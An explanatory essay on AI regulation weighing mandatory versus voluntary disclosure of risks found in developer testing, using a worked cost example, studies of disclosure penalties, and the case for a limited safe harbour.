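A developer can only disclose a danger it has looked for. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) models companies that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company that tests can publish good results and hide bad ones. If the law requires companies to disclose everything they know, testing is less attractive, so fewer companies do it. Under this rule, customers have no reason to suspect a silent company, because its silence means only that it did not test. Either rule can be better for society, depending on how much testing the duty to disclose discourages.

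For example, suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to run a test that has a 10% chance of revealing a danger, which would lead to restrictions costing the company $1 billion. A good result would be worth $50 million in customers' confidence. Testing would lose the company $55 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would not test.

The body could make the test compulsory. A $100 million fine for skipping it would make testing the cheaper choice. The body could also ease the restrictions that follow when a company promptly discloses a danger. If those restrictions cost the company only $300 million, testing would gain it $15 million on average even without a fine. A pause that stops every developer may already deter testing less than one that stops only the developer that reported the danger, because that developer would not fall behind its rivals.

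If testing were compulsory, everyone would know that a result exists, so a company's silence would be informative again. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that without a duty to document risks, developers have a perverse incentive to suppress the documentation, and that outside scrutiny of the same documents can give developers a reason to act carefully. But a regulator may not know which tests are worth their cost, and a company could run the required test badly or avoid any test not on the list.

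Heavier penalties for concealment can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies sellers who must pay damages if buyers later learn that they withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of getting caught, makes these sellers disclose less often. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. The result may not apply to catastrophic risks from AI, because no developer could compensate the world for a catastrophe, but it is a reason not to assume that larger fines always produce more disclosure.

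The gentler approach is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish companies for certain information if they report it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants favoured such protection because companies may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know about risks. However, a reckless company could confess just to escape punishment. A safe harbour should therefore cover a bad result that the company reports promptly, but not false records or harm the company has already caused. It should also leave the body free to restrict the model, which may still be dangerous after the company reports the result.
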